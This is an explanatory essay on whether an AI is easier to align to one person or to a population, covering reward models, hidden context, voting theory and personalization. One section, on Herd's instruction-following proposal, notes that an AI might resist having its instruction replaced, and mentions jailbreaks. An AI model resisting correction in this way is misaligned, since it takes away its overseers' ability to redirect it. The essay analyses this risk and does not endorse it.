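# Is it easier to align an AI to one person than to a population?

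## What it means to align an AI to one person or to many

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. That definition doesn't specify whose preferences count. A developer can build an assistant to act on the preferences of the one person using it, or on those of a whole population taken together. The preferences the AI should act on are its *target*. A single person's answers change from one day to the next and are easily influenced, while averages over many people are often steadier. A one-person target therefore may not be simpler, though people often assume it is because one person has nobody to disagree with.

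A user might ask an AI assistant for comments on a short story. The assistant could reply bluntly that the ending fails and the last page should be cut, or it could reply gently, giving the same advice after two paragraphs of praise. If the assistant serves only that user, the developer has to find out which reply the user prefers. If one version serves a million users, and some prefer the blunt reply while others prefer the gentle one, the developer still has to choose how it replies.

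Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "single/single delegation" for one human stakeholder delegating to one AI system, and "multi/single delegation" for several stakeholders delegating to one system. The single stakeholder can also be an institution, if it is organized and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They say that it is an open research question when an institution meets this condition. They expect a powerful system built for one stakeholder to attract others who want a share in controlling it, though they grant that the single case is tempting to study first because it is perhaps "conceptually simpler".

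### From answers to a reward model

People recognize a good reply more easily than they can describe one, so developers ask them to judge examples. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs by how much people would prefer them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of what follows a model's initial training on text. Other parts teach the format of a conversation or reward correct answers in fields such as mathematics. RLHF handles matters of style and taste that have no correct answer, such as whether a reply should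 be blunt or gentle.

The judgments come in two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". In a rating, the person scores a single reply, say from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on comparisons, and they often record only which reply won, not by how much. A comparison also doesn't show whether either reply is good, so the winner may still be a bad one.

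To turn choices into scores, developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other:

P(blunt chosen over gentle) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the blunt reply minus the score of the gentle reply.

Suppose the blunt reply scores 2.1 and the gentle one 1.0. Then the difference, d, is 1.1, and the formula gives a 75% chance that the person picks blunt. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities fit those choices as closely as possible.

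The last step of RLHF can magnify whatever preferences the scores contain. Training rewards high-scoring outputs but penalizes drift away from the original language model, and a setting usually written β controls the balance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealized case, the trained model's probability of each reply is proportional to the original probability multiplied by e^(β × score). If the untrained assistant was blunt half the time and the data moderately favor bluntness, a β of 1 might make it blunt 75% of the time, while a β of 3 would make it blunt 96% of the time.

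The 75% might describe one user who picks the blunt reply three times out of four, or a million users, 750,000 of whom always pick blunt and 250,000 of whom always pick gentle. If the data doesn't record who answered, the reward model learns the same scores from either dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and treat momentary noise in one person's choices and a difference between two people the same way mathematically.

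A *pooled reward model* is trained on everybody's answers as if they came from a single person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the preferences of a "mythical" user, who may not resemble any real one. A *personal reward model* also takes the user's identity as input, so the same reply can score differently for different people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to build one. The most direct is to train a separate model for each user on that user's answers alone.

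Even when all the answers come from one user, the 75% can have several causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that it can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it is then defensible. They add that the same figure could come from the order of the replies on the screen, or from a person who has no view and answers only because an answer is required. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish these cases.

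### Three targets for a population

How an assistant should reply to a million users can have three different right answers, depending on what its developer means by aligning it to all of them. Suppose 600,000 users slightly prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, rating the blunt reply 0.6 and the gentle one 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 400,000 strongly prefer the gentle reply, rating it 0.9 and the blunt one 0.1.

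One possible target is the average preference. The blunt reply averages 0.40 across the million users and the gentle one 0.66, so by this measure the assistant should be gentle. Calculating the average requires knowing how strongly each person feels, on a scale that is comparable between people. One choice from each person does not reveal that, but many choices by the same person could. Gölz and colleagues point out that if each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, repeated answers to the same questions would recover the strength of that user's preferences. Some inconsistency is useful evidence here, because people's answers vary more when their preferences are weaker. With a plausible amount of noise, a user from the larger group would pick blunt about 62% of the time, while a user from the smaller group would pick gentle about 98% of the time.

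A collective ranking or decision is a different target. If each user votes for the reply they prefer, the blunt reply wins 60 to 40. Voting is one form of *aggregation*, any rule that turns many people's preferences into one score, ranking or decision. With three or more options, reasonable rules can disagree, and Arrow's theorem shows that no ranking rule satisfies all of a short list of modest conditions. A pooled reward model also applies an aggregation rule, although its developers may think of it as plain statistics. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the reply to a randomly drawn alternative. This favors replies that few people object to over replies that divide people, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that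 the resulting ranking can differ from a ranking by average preference.

The last target is the full spread of views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an opinion held by 70% of a population, which the model should express 70% of the time. By this standard, our assistant would be blunt in 60% of its replies. This can make sense for opinion questions, but it works poorly for feedback on stories. If the assistant picks at random in those proportions, only 52% of users get the reply they prefer, fewer than if it were blunt with everyone. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe a more extreme hypothetical, in which two equal groups choose option A with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses these probabilities. The model matches the population's 50-50 split but misrepresents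 both groups. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat serving an individual as a separate goal, because a model can succeed with a population without achieving it.

### The parts of a rating

To compare a one-person target with a population target, it helps to split a rating into parts:

rating = shared component + personal component + occasion noise

The *shared component* is what people in general think of the item. The *personal component* is how far one person's stable view differs from the general view. *Occasion noise* is the part that changes when the same person answers again. Suppose users in general would rate the blunt reply 4 out of 7, and one user would rate it 5.5 on average over many occasions. On Monday, after a bad night, this user rates it 4.5. The shared component is 4, the personal component is +1.5 and Monday's occasion noise is −1.

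Each part has a variance, a measure of how widely it ranges across items and people, and psychologists have estimated these variances for judgments of taste. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and rate them all again a week later. The second session was needed because one rating of each item isn't enough to tell a lasting personal taste from a passing mood. Half the participants followed their own taste, and the other half had to guess the taste of others. In the first group, the variance divided as follows.

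| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Personal component | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Occasion noise (residual error) | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Rater's general level | 9.9% | 13.2% |

The last row reflects some people's tendency to give everything higher marks. These people may use the scale differently or have different tastes, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because a habit that lifts both options equally cancels out. The shares depend heavily on what people are judging, so we cannot infer the shares for an assistant's replies from either column.

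Averaging the ratings of one item over a whole population cancels the personal components, because they are by definition departures from the general view. It also cancels the occasion noise, as long as one person's noise is independent of another's. This leaves the shared component, which is the target when a developer aims at the average preference. The target for one person is the shared component plus that person's own component, and occasion noise is part of neither target. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that is noise, meaning unwanted variation, from disagreement that is signal. By that test, the personal component is noise to a developer who wants the population average but signal to one who wants to serve a single user.

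The equation does not give the majority decision or the full spread of views, because both depend on how personal components are distributed, which an average does not show. Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If nearly all raters favor longer replies regardless of content, that tendency is part of the shared component, however many people answer.

*Self-agreement* is how often, or how closely, a person repeats an earlier answer to the same question; psychologists call it test-retest reliability. Leaving aside the rater's general level, the model predicts that the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings equals the shared and personal variance divided by the total of all three parts. For the faces, it predicts 0.79, and Leder and colleagues measured 0.80. The predicted correlation between two different people is the shared variance alone divided by the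 same total. This gives 0.50, and they measured 0.48 to 0.58. The gap between the two correlations comes from the personal component. For comparisons, self-agreement is the proportion of choices a person repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart, and made the same choice 68% of the time.

The consistency of a person's own judgments limits what personalization can achieve. Dong and colleagues define the *room for personalization* as the gap between that consistency and how well a pooled model predicts the person. If the gap is small, a personal reward model can improve little on the pooled one.

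A rater's answers can be highly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant "supportive". A person's criteria may also shift with experience, new contexts and new goals, as Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) observe in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. A retest after a week would catch little of that shift, but after a year the person's preferences may have changed.

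### Three senses of "easier"

A target can be easier to define, easier to learn or harder to distort, and the same target need not win on all three.

Defining the target means saying what would count as success. For the single user, success is giving the reply the user prefers, which is harder to identify if the user wants bluntness in the morning and praise at night, or has never thought about it. For the million, the developer must first choose between the average preference, a collective decision and the full spread of preferences. As the example showed, that choice can reverse the answer.

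A developer has to estimate the target from users' answers, and one user will have the patience to give only so many. When Dong and colleagues tested how reward models adapt to new users, they allowed 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per user, while their full datasets contained between 53,000 and 333,000. A million users can supply far more answers even if each gives only one or two, but only a sample of them will take part, and the developer has to generalize from that sample to everyone else.

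Distortion occurs when something pushes the answers away from the preferences they should reveal. The single user may pick the gentle reply because it flatters, and an assistant that learns from that choice will flatter more. In a population, people can misreport their preferences to steer the result. Someone who would honestly rate the blunt reply 4 and the gentle one 3 can enter 5 and 1 to pull the averages further in favor of the blunt reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that RLHF gives people this kind of reason to misreport.

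### Three views and what divides them

The first view is that one person is easier to align to, because nobody has to reconcile that person's preferences with anyone else's. The second is that a population is easier, because averaging cancels the noise and peculiarities that make an individual's preferences hard to infer. The third is that the two problems are the same, because one person's answers on different occasions conflict much as different people's answers do, so both sets of answers have to be combined.

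Researchers can measure much of what is in dispute. What matters most is the size of occasion noise (variation in one person's answers from one occasion to another) relative to the personal component (stable differences between people). If people differ greatly but answer consistently, asking the user a few questions will predict their preferences better than any average. If people differ little and answer inconsistently, the average will often predict the user's preferences better than the user's own last answer. It also matters whether a person's inconsistency is random, in which case asking again and averaging helps, or depends on wording and presentation, in which case it may not. Researchers can also measure how many answers a personal reward model needs before it outperforms a pooled one, and whether flattery, persuasion or organized misreporting affects one person more than a population.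 However, developers cannot determine by measurement which of the three population targets to adopt, and aligning an AI to one person may seem harder than aligning it to an average but easier than aligning it to a collective decision.

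## The case that one person is easier

When an assistant serves one user, nobody else's preferences compete with that user's. A writer who wants blunt comments on a short story can have them without affecting anyone who would rather have praise. If the assistant isn't sure how much criticism is welcome, it can ask and get an answer in seconds, and if it guesses wrong, the writer can correct it. The writer's answer settles the matter, because nobody has a better claim to decide how blunt the comments should be. Nobody can answer for a million users in this way, and a correction from one of them may look like a mistake to another.

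This view does not depend on people being consistent. A population consists of individuals, so a developer who wants to serve a population faces everything that makes a single person hard to understand, including conflict within that person, and also has to deal with disagreement between people. If this is right, the population can be easier only if individual difficulties cancel out when many people answer, or if a developer can serve a population without understanding each member.

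### Following one person's instructions

An AI that serves one person may not have to learn that person's preferences in depth, because it can wait for instructions. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) compares two ways developers might try to make the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human abilities across the board) safe. They could train it to follow human values or to follow the instructions of its *principal*, the person in charge of it. Herd expects developers to favor instruction-following and thinks it is probably easier.

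Instruction-following is attractive mainly because it leaves room for mistakes. If an AI acts on its own understanding of human values, that understanding has to be right before anyone deploys it. An AI that follows instructions can explain how it interprets an instruction, predict what its plan would lead to and wait for approval, a procedure that Herd calls "do what I mean and check". If a hospital director tells such a system to shorten waiting times and it proposes turning away the sickest patients, the director can reject the plan without either of them needing a complete theory of what hospitals are for. The principal can also order the system to be honest about its own aims, which would help people find out whether its training had worked.

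Herd concedes that the approach is harder than it first seemed. An AI trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that instruction, since a replaced instruction never gets completed. Herd tentatively suggests ranking the AI's aims, with shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second, and completing the current task third. Herd admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack". The AI also has to recognize its principal and resist impostors. Herd assumes that skilled users can jailbreak every new language model, that is, get it to follow instructions that its developer has ruled out.

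Herd compares instructions with values, and only indirectly compares one person with many. A committee can give instructions too, and an AI can try to learn one person's deeper values. The number of people matters because a single principal can always clear up an ambiguity by giving another instruction. Two committee members may give conflicting instructions, and Herd lists handling such conflicts as an open problem. Humanity as a whole gives no instructions, so an AI meant to serve it has to infer what humanity wants.

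An instruction-following AI also can't ignore everyone except its principal. A commenter replying to Herd argued that capable AI will receive too many kinds of potentially harmful request for a list of prohibitions to cover, so it will have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires a good grasp of human values. Herd accepts much of this and regards instruction-following as a stepping stone to value alignment. The one-person target is therefore easier partly because it postpones the work of reconciling what different people want.

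### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

People's interests can conflict even in a small group. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022) describes a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Miller compares the robot to a butler in a house full of hidden agendas. In another example, an AI advises a platoon in battle. The Pentagon bought it to win with few casualties, the lieutenant and sergeants who use it have careers and families to think about, and its design may not take nearby civilians into account at all.

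Voting can fail to settle such conflicts. Suppose the robot asks three family members to rank three dinners.

| | Favorite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
| Father | Pasta | Soup | Curry |
| Teenager | Soup | Curry | Pasta |

The mother and the teenager prefer curry to pasta. The mother and the father prefer pasta to soup. But the father and the teenager prefer soup to curry, so the majority preferences run in a circle. Whichever dinner the robot serves, two of the three people would prefer the same other dinner. If the robot holds a vote between two dinners and then a vote between the winner and the third, the order decides the outcome. Soup wins if the robot starts with curry against pasta, and curry wins if it starts with pasta against soup. The Marquis de Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in 1785. If the robot were cooking for only one of the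 three, it could simply serve that person's favorite.

Other voting rules avoid cycles, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that they all give up something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
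- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they place a third.

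With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, while a rule that copies the mother's ranking every night fails only non-dictatorship. Aligning an AI to one person amounts to the second rule, and there is nothing wrong with that when a matter concerns only that person. This is the most exact sense in which a target is easier to define for one person. But Arrow assumes that each person has a complete ranking without cycles, which real people may lack.

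A developer can still align an AI to a population, but must relax one of the theorem's conditions or use more information than rankings contain. There are reasonable ways to do both. Users' preferences may be orderly enough that cycles never arise. Suppose replies differ only in how blunt they are, and each user likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields a ranking. The top-ranked reply is the favorite of the median voter, who has as many people wanting more bluntness as wanting less. Preferences about length or formality might well be single-peaked too.

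A developer can also give up independence. Under the Borda count, an option earns points for its place in each person's ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates, with four points for the top place and one for the bottom, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the one voter who prefers A then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. Pooled reward models rank replies by their Borda score, so they share this weakness.

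Arrow's framework also uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. If people instead grade the options with a shared set of words, such as "good" and "poor", ranking options by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility, the value that person attaches to an outcome, to somebody else's. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that the impossibility remains even if each person's strength of preference is measured, unless the scales are comparable between people.

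### What a pooled reward model does with disagreement

A reward model gives every option a number, so its ranking cannot contain a cycle. Trained on the family's choices, it would give all three dinners the same score. Two options cannot form a cycle, but a pooled reward model can still fail to reflect how strongly people prefer one to the other.

Suppose 60% of users favor reply A over reply B by 2 units and 40% favor B by 5, where a unit is a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry score. Users in the majority pick A 88% of the time, and users in the minority pick it less than 1% of the time. If the developer pools their answers, the share of choices that goes to A is

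0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.53

so the pooled model scores A higher, by about 0.12 units. The users' average preference for A over B is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

which puts B ahead by 0.8 units. More data will not correct this error, and the minority cannot correct it by caring more. Each person gets one choice per comparison, and the majority's choices alone give A 52.8% of the total, however much the minority dislikes it. Strength of preference does leave some trace in how consistently people choose, so pooled training would switch to B if the majority favored A by less than about 1.6 units. The average switches much sooner, once that figure falls below 3.3.

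No other analysis of the same records could recover the average either. A second population, in which every user favors A by 0.12 units, would also pick A 53% of the time. If nobody records who gave which answer, the two datasets look identical, even though B has the higher average in the first population and A has it in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in scores.

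The hidden context here is who gave each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose assistant advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

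Pooling does no such harm if people's preferences vary randomly around the average, with the same distribution for every reply. The pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average preference. The harm arises when one side of a disagreement has much more at stake. Even then, ranking by average preference is not always safer, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be "quite dangerous".

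Serving one person removes the rater's identity from the hidden context, but other hidden context remains, such as the standard the rater applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and half which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, each with one safe reply and one harmful one. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful reply for 4% of the prompts. A model trained on both halves, with no record of which standard applied, preferred it for 25%. The researchers cut this to 13% by using a model that estimated a range of scores for each reply and judging replies by the bottom of the range. One person who judged by helpfulness on some days and harmlessness on others would create the same problem.

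Pooled training is also sensitive to which replies the developer happens to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's score | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B's score | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Reply 2 has the highest average. But if reply 3's share of the comparison data rises from 2% to 4%, a standard training method switches from ranking reply 2 first to ranking reply 1 first, even with unlimited data. This violates Arrow's independence condition. Shirali and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them, the Borda ranking depended on how often each answer option appeared in the comparisons, and in 136 the winner did too. They inferred people's scores from the survey answers using an assumed formula, so these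 figures suggest that ordinary disagreements can trigger the problem, but they don't estimate how often it affects AI systems in use.

### The price of recovering the average

If the developer records who gave each answer, the developer can recover the average. Even when the developer knows only that two answers came from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people disagree about a pair of replies and partly correct for that disagreement. To recover the average exactly, they consider a much richer dataset, in which a representative of every type of user judges every pair.

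Shirali and colleagues study *direct alignment*, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a reward model first. A direct method is *consistent* if, with enough data, it produces the assistant that best serves the average preference. It is *sample-efficient* if it makes good use of its data. They prove that no direct method of the usual form can be both when there are more than three types of user whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A consistent method has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

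The 60/40 example shows how wasteful that can be. In it, three of five equally common types favor A by 2 units, and the other two favor B by 5. When all five representatives agree, they choose B about 55 times as often as A. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 4, and dividing it by the five types gives B's average lead of 0.8. But all five agree in only about 17 of every 10,000 comparisons, and the method discards the rest.

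Shirali and colleagues' practical solution is to train a separate reward model for each type of user, average the scores and use the result to relabel the data. This method is consistent and discards no data, though it requires more training and storage. It also supports the view that one person is easier, because the developer has to solve several smaller problems before solving the large one. However, these smaller problems concern types of people, not individuals, because the researchers consider it impractical to learn every individual's preferences from limited data. The benefit may also be modest. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a pooled reward model matched the true average preference in 89.6% of cases, and one trained on unanimous answers matched it in 93.9%.

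### Serving people separately

If merging preferences causes the trouble, a developer could stop merging them. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A model that follows the majority serves the minority badly, and the problem grows when people differ in several ways at once. If opinion split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated preferences, only 22% of users would be in the majority on all three.

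Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem as motivation but grants that its formal conditions do not carry over directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and reward models produce continuous scores. The more practical claim is that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else's assistant worse. Gârbacea points to gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks. This claim depends on how accurately a model can learn one person's preferences, which cannot be determined from voting theory.

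Gârbacea also responds to the objection that a model for every user would cost too much, arguing that developers can keep one shared model and add a small set of adjustable parameters for each person. Gârbacea adds that existing software can serve thousands of these sets from a single graphics chip. In response to the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn, Gârbacea argues that communication style and level of expertise are fairly stable while urgency and appetite for risk vary with the situation, so a model should treat them differently. This is plausible, but it is a claim about self-agreement, so it needs evidence from asking the same people the same questions more than once.

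The objection most relevant to the comparison with a population is that billions of assistants that behave differently would leave no shared standard to hold them to. Gârbacea responds with "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and format would depend on the user, while factual accuracy, safety and the treatment of third parties would be the same for everyone. But somebody has to set that boundary for everyone, and Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a way to contest the result. A collective decision is therefore still necessary, although it covers fewer matters.

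A far more radical proposal would leave people almost nothing to decide together. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides alignment into extracting each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks merging is the hardest of these tasks and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. Yampolskiy proposes that superintelligent AI instead give each person a separate simulated world, realistic enough to pass for the real one, and keep adjusting it to that person's values. The world's other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life, so the AI would not need to weigh their wishes. Two people could share a world if they accepted a common set of values, but it would fit each of them less closely, and they would have the option of a "divorce".

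Yampolskiy expects a system that gives each person a private simulated world to be less complex than one that serves everybody at once, and therefore easier to build and safeguard. He assumes that someone has found a way to extract a person's values accurately, which people who doubt that one person is easier would dispute. Conflict also remains possible because the simulations need physical computers, and something has to protect the computers, share out resources and stop people who want to sabotage other people's worlds. Yampolskiy acknowledges these problems and leaves them for future work. Many people also want things that a private world cannot supply, such as real friends or an influence on what happens to others.

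### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes merging preferences look much more manageable, which suggests that the individual is the hard part. Harsanyi considered choices between lotteries, which, unlike a ranking, show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose a user likes blunt replies best, mixed ones next and gentle ones least, and is indifferent between a mixed reply for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of a blunt reply and a 20% chance of a gentle one. If gentle scores 0 and blunt scores 1, mixed scores 0.8. A person is rational in the theorem's sense if there is one set of such scores, or utilities, for which they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

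Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact version. Suppose that every individual is rational in this sense and that society's preferences are too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant

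Under the conditions so far, some weights could be zero, which would ignore a person, or negative, which would count that person's gain as society's loss. All the weights are positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and everyone else finds it at least as good. For given individual utilities, the weights are unique up to a common scaling factor if each person has a preference between some two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between.

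Harsanyi's theorem suggests that designers can go from one person to many by learning each person's utilities, choosing weights and adding up the results. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this method to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to base an AI built for all of humanity on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay concludes that designers should probably drop any other term they hoped to add to the sum, such as one for equality, because the theorem's assumptions are more trustworthy than the intuition behind the extra term.

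Those assumptions are stronger than they look. Real people often choose between gambles in ways that no single set of utilities can explain. The theorem also takes the odds as given, but people disagree about what a policy will lead to. And it is debatable whether society should be rational in the same sense as an individual. If two patients equally need the only dose of a medicine, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to simply give it to one of them, but both procedures score the same in an equally weighted sum of their utilities.

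The biggest gap is that Harsanyi's conditions guarantee that weights exist but do not fix a fair set of them, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. A user's utilities still describe the same choices if a developer multiplies them all by ten. In the 60/40 example, B leads by 0.8 only if a unit counts the same for everyone. If a unit for someone in the minority counts for less than 0.6 of a unit for someone in the majority, A wins. The Bradley-Terry model's unit does not settle the weights, because it measures how reliably a person picks one reply over another, and a decisive person does not necessarily have more at stake than a hesitant one.

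Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem offers only a way of representing society's preferences and has little ethical content. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem against this charge in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They begin with an independent utilitarian ranking, which judges riskless outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. They show that any observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must judge by a weighted version of that sum. This ties the theorem more closely to utilitarianism, but showing that everyone's weight should be equal still requires a separate argument.

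### The step from one person to a group

Miller and a commenter called harfe debated on the Effective Altruism Forum how much work would remain once someone had aligned an AGI to one person. Both think that aligning an AGI to one person is hard, and that aligning it to a group from scratch is harder. They also agree that extending a solution for one person to a group would be hard, but disagree about how hard. harfe thinks the extension is much easier than aligning an AGI to one person, and so thinks researchers should begin with the individual and put more of their resources there. Miller suspects that the extension is the harder step, and doubts that a solution for one person would help much with a complicated group.

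Miller argues from game theory that a single agent cannot, even in principle, represent the collective interests of a group whose members' interests conflict, apart from special cases such as agreeing on which side of the road to drive. Miller adds that recommendation systems already learn individual preferences fairly well. When another participant suggested using Harsanyi's theorem to combine individuals' preferences, Miller answered that people are not rational in the sense the theorem requires and that groups have no reason to accept the result. Miller made the comparison that nations would not give unlimited power to a United Nations that promised to apply the theorem fairly.

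The claim about what is possible in principle goes too far, because once somebody has fixed the weights, a weighted sum is a coherent objective that an AI could pursue for a divided group. Recommendation systems are also weak evidence that aligning an AGI to one person is easy, since predicting which film that person will enjoy is a very different task. Miller's point about consent is stronger. People who lose under one set of weights can reasonably ask for another, and nothing in the group's preferences shows who is right.

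Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the developer has to achieve. If the developer may choose how much weight each person's preferences get, going from one person to many mostly means learning more people's preferences and adding them up, as harfe's ordering suggests. If the group has to accept those weights, the developer also faces a political problem that better models of individuals will not solve. Miller worries that if nobody solves it, whichever subgroup controls the AI's design and training will end up controlling everybody else.

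## The case that a population is easier

A developer can serve a population without understanding every member of it, because one person's mistakes barely affect the average. Suppose a user who would normally rate a blunt reply 5 out of 7 sleeps badly and rates it 2. An assistant relying only on this rating will be wrong by three points. If 99 other people also rated the reply, the low rating reduces the average by 0.03 points, and someone else's unusually high rating may offset it.

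People who think a population is easier to align to can accept that its members disagree. If the target is the average preference, a developer can average out their disagreements in the same way as the effects of their bad moods.

### How the errors compare

The three-part model of a rating shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared component accounts for 0.40 of the variance in ratings, the personal component for 0.26 and occasion noise for 0.34. The self-agreement correlation would then be 0.66, the sum of the shared and personal parts.

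The error of an estimate is its average squared distance from the target. If a developer asks n people to rate a reply once each, every rating differs from the shared component by that person's personal component plus occasion noise. As long as these differences are independent, averaging divides their variance by n:

error for the population average = (0.26 + 0.34) / n

With 100 people, the error is 0.006. When the target is one person, the personal component is part of what the developer wants to know, so only the noise counts as error. One answer from that person has an error of 0.34, 57 times as large. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical miss is about 0.12 points for the population and 0.87 points for the person.

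But this compares 100 answers with one. If the person gives 100 independent answers to the same question, the error falls to 0.34/100 = 0.0034, which is smaller than the population's 0.006. With equal numbers of answers, the one-person target always has the smaller error, because differences between people's tastes don't add to it. The population's advantage is that a developer can get more answers from it.

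That advantage is still large in practice. A hundred people can rate the same reply in one afternoon, but one person who rates it 100 times in an afternoon will remember the earlier ratings and repeat them, mistakes included. If the person waits a week between answers, as Leder and colleagues' participants did, collecting the 57 answers needed to match the crowd's accuracy will take more than a year, and by then the person's taste may have changed. The developer would also need 57 answers from every other user. Learning a million users' separate views of one reply this accurately would take 57 million answers, while 100 are enough to learn the average view.

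Cancellation works less well for the other two population targets. If the developer wants the full spread of views, single answers exaggerate it, because they vary around the shared component with a variance of 0.60, of which only 0.26 is lasting disagreement. Asking more people measures the 0.60 more precisely but doesn't separate lasting disagreement from noise, so the developer has to ask some people twice. In a vote, noise shrinks the margin. If 60% of people prefer the blunt reply, and everyone picks the reply they like less 30% of the time, the blunt reply gets 54% of the votes. It still wins, but its margin falls from 20 points to 8.

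### Predicting one person from the crowd

Other people's answers can also help an assistant that serves only one user. Under the illustrative figures, the average answer of a very large crowd differs from a user's stable view only by the personal component, an error of 0.26. A single answer from the user has an error of 0.34, so the crowd average is the better predictor. With two independent answers from the user, the error falls to 0.17, lower than the crowd's.

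The developer doesn't have to choose between them. If a blend gives weight w to the user's answer and the remaining 1 − w to the crowd average, it lets in part of the noise and misses part of the personal component:

error of the blend = w² × 0.34 + (1 − w)² × 0.26

The blend's error is smallest when w is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.34), or about 0.43. It is then about 0.15, well below the error of either source alone and slightly below that of two answers from the user. As the user gives more answers, the best blend gives less weight to the crowd.

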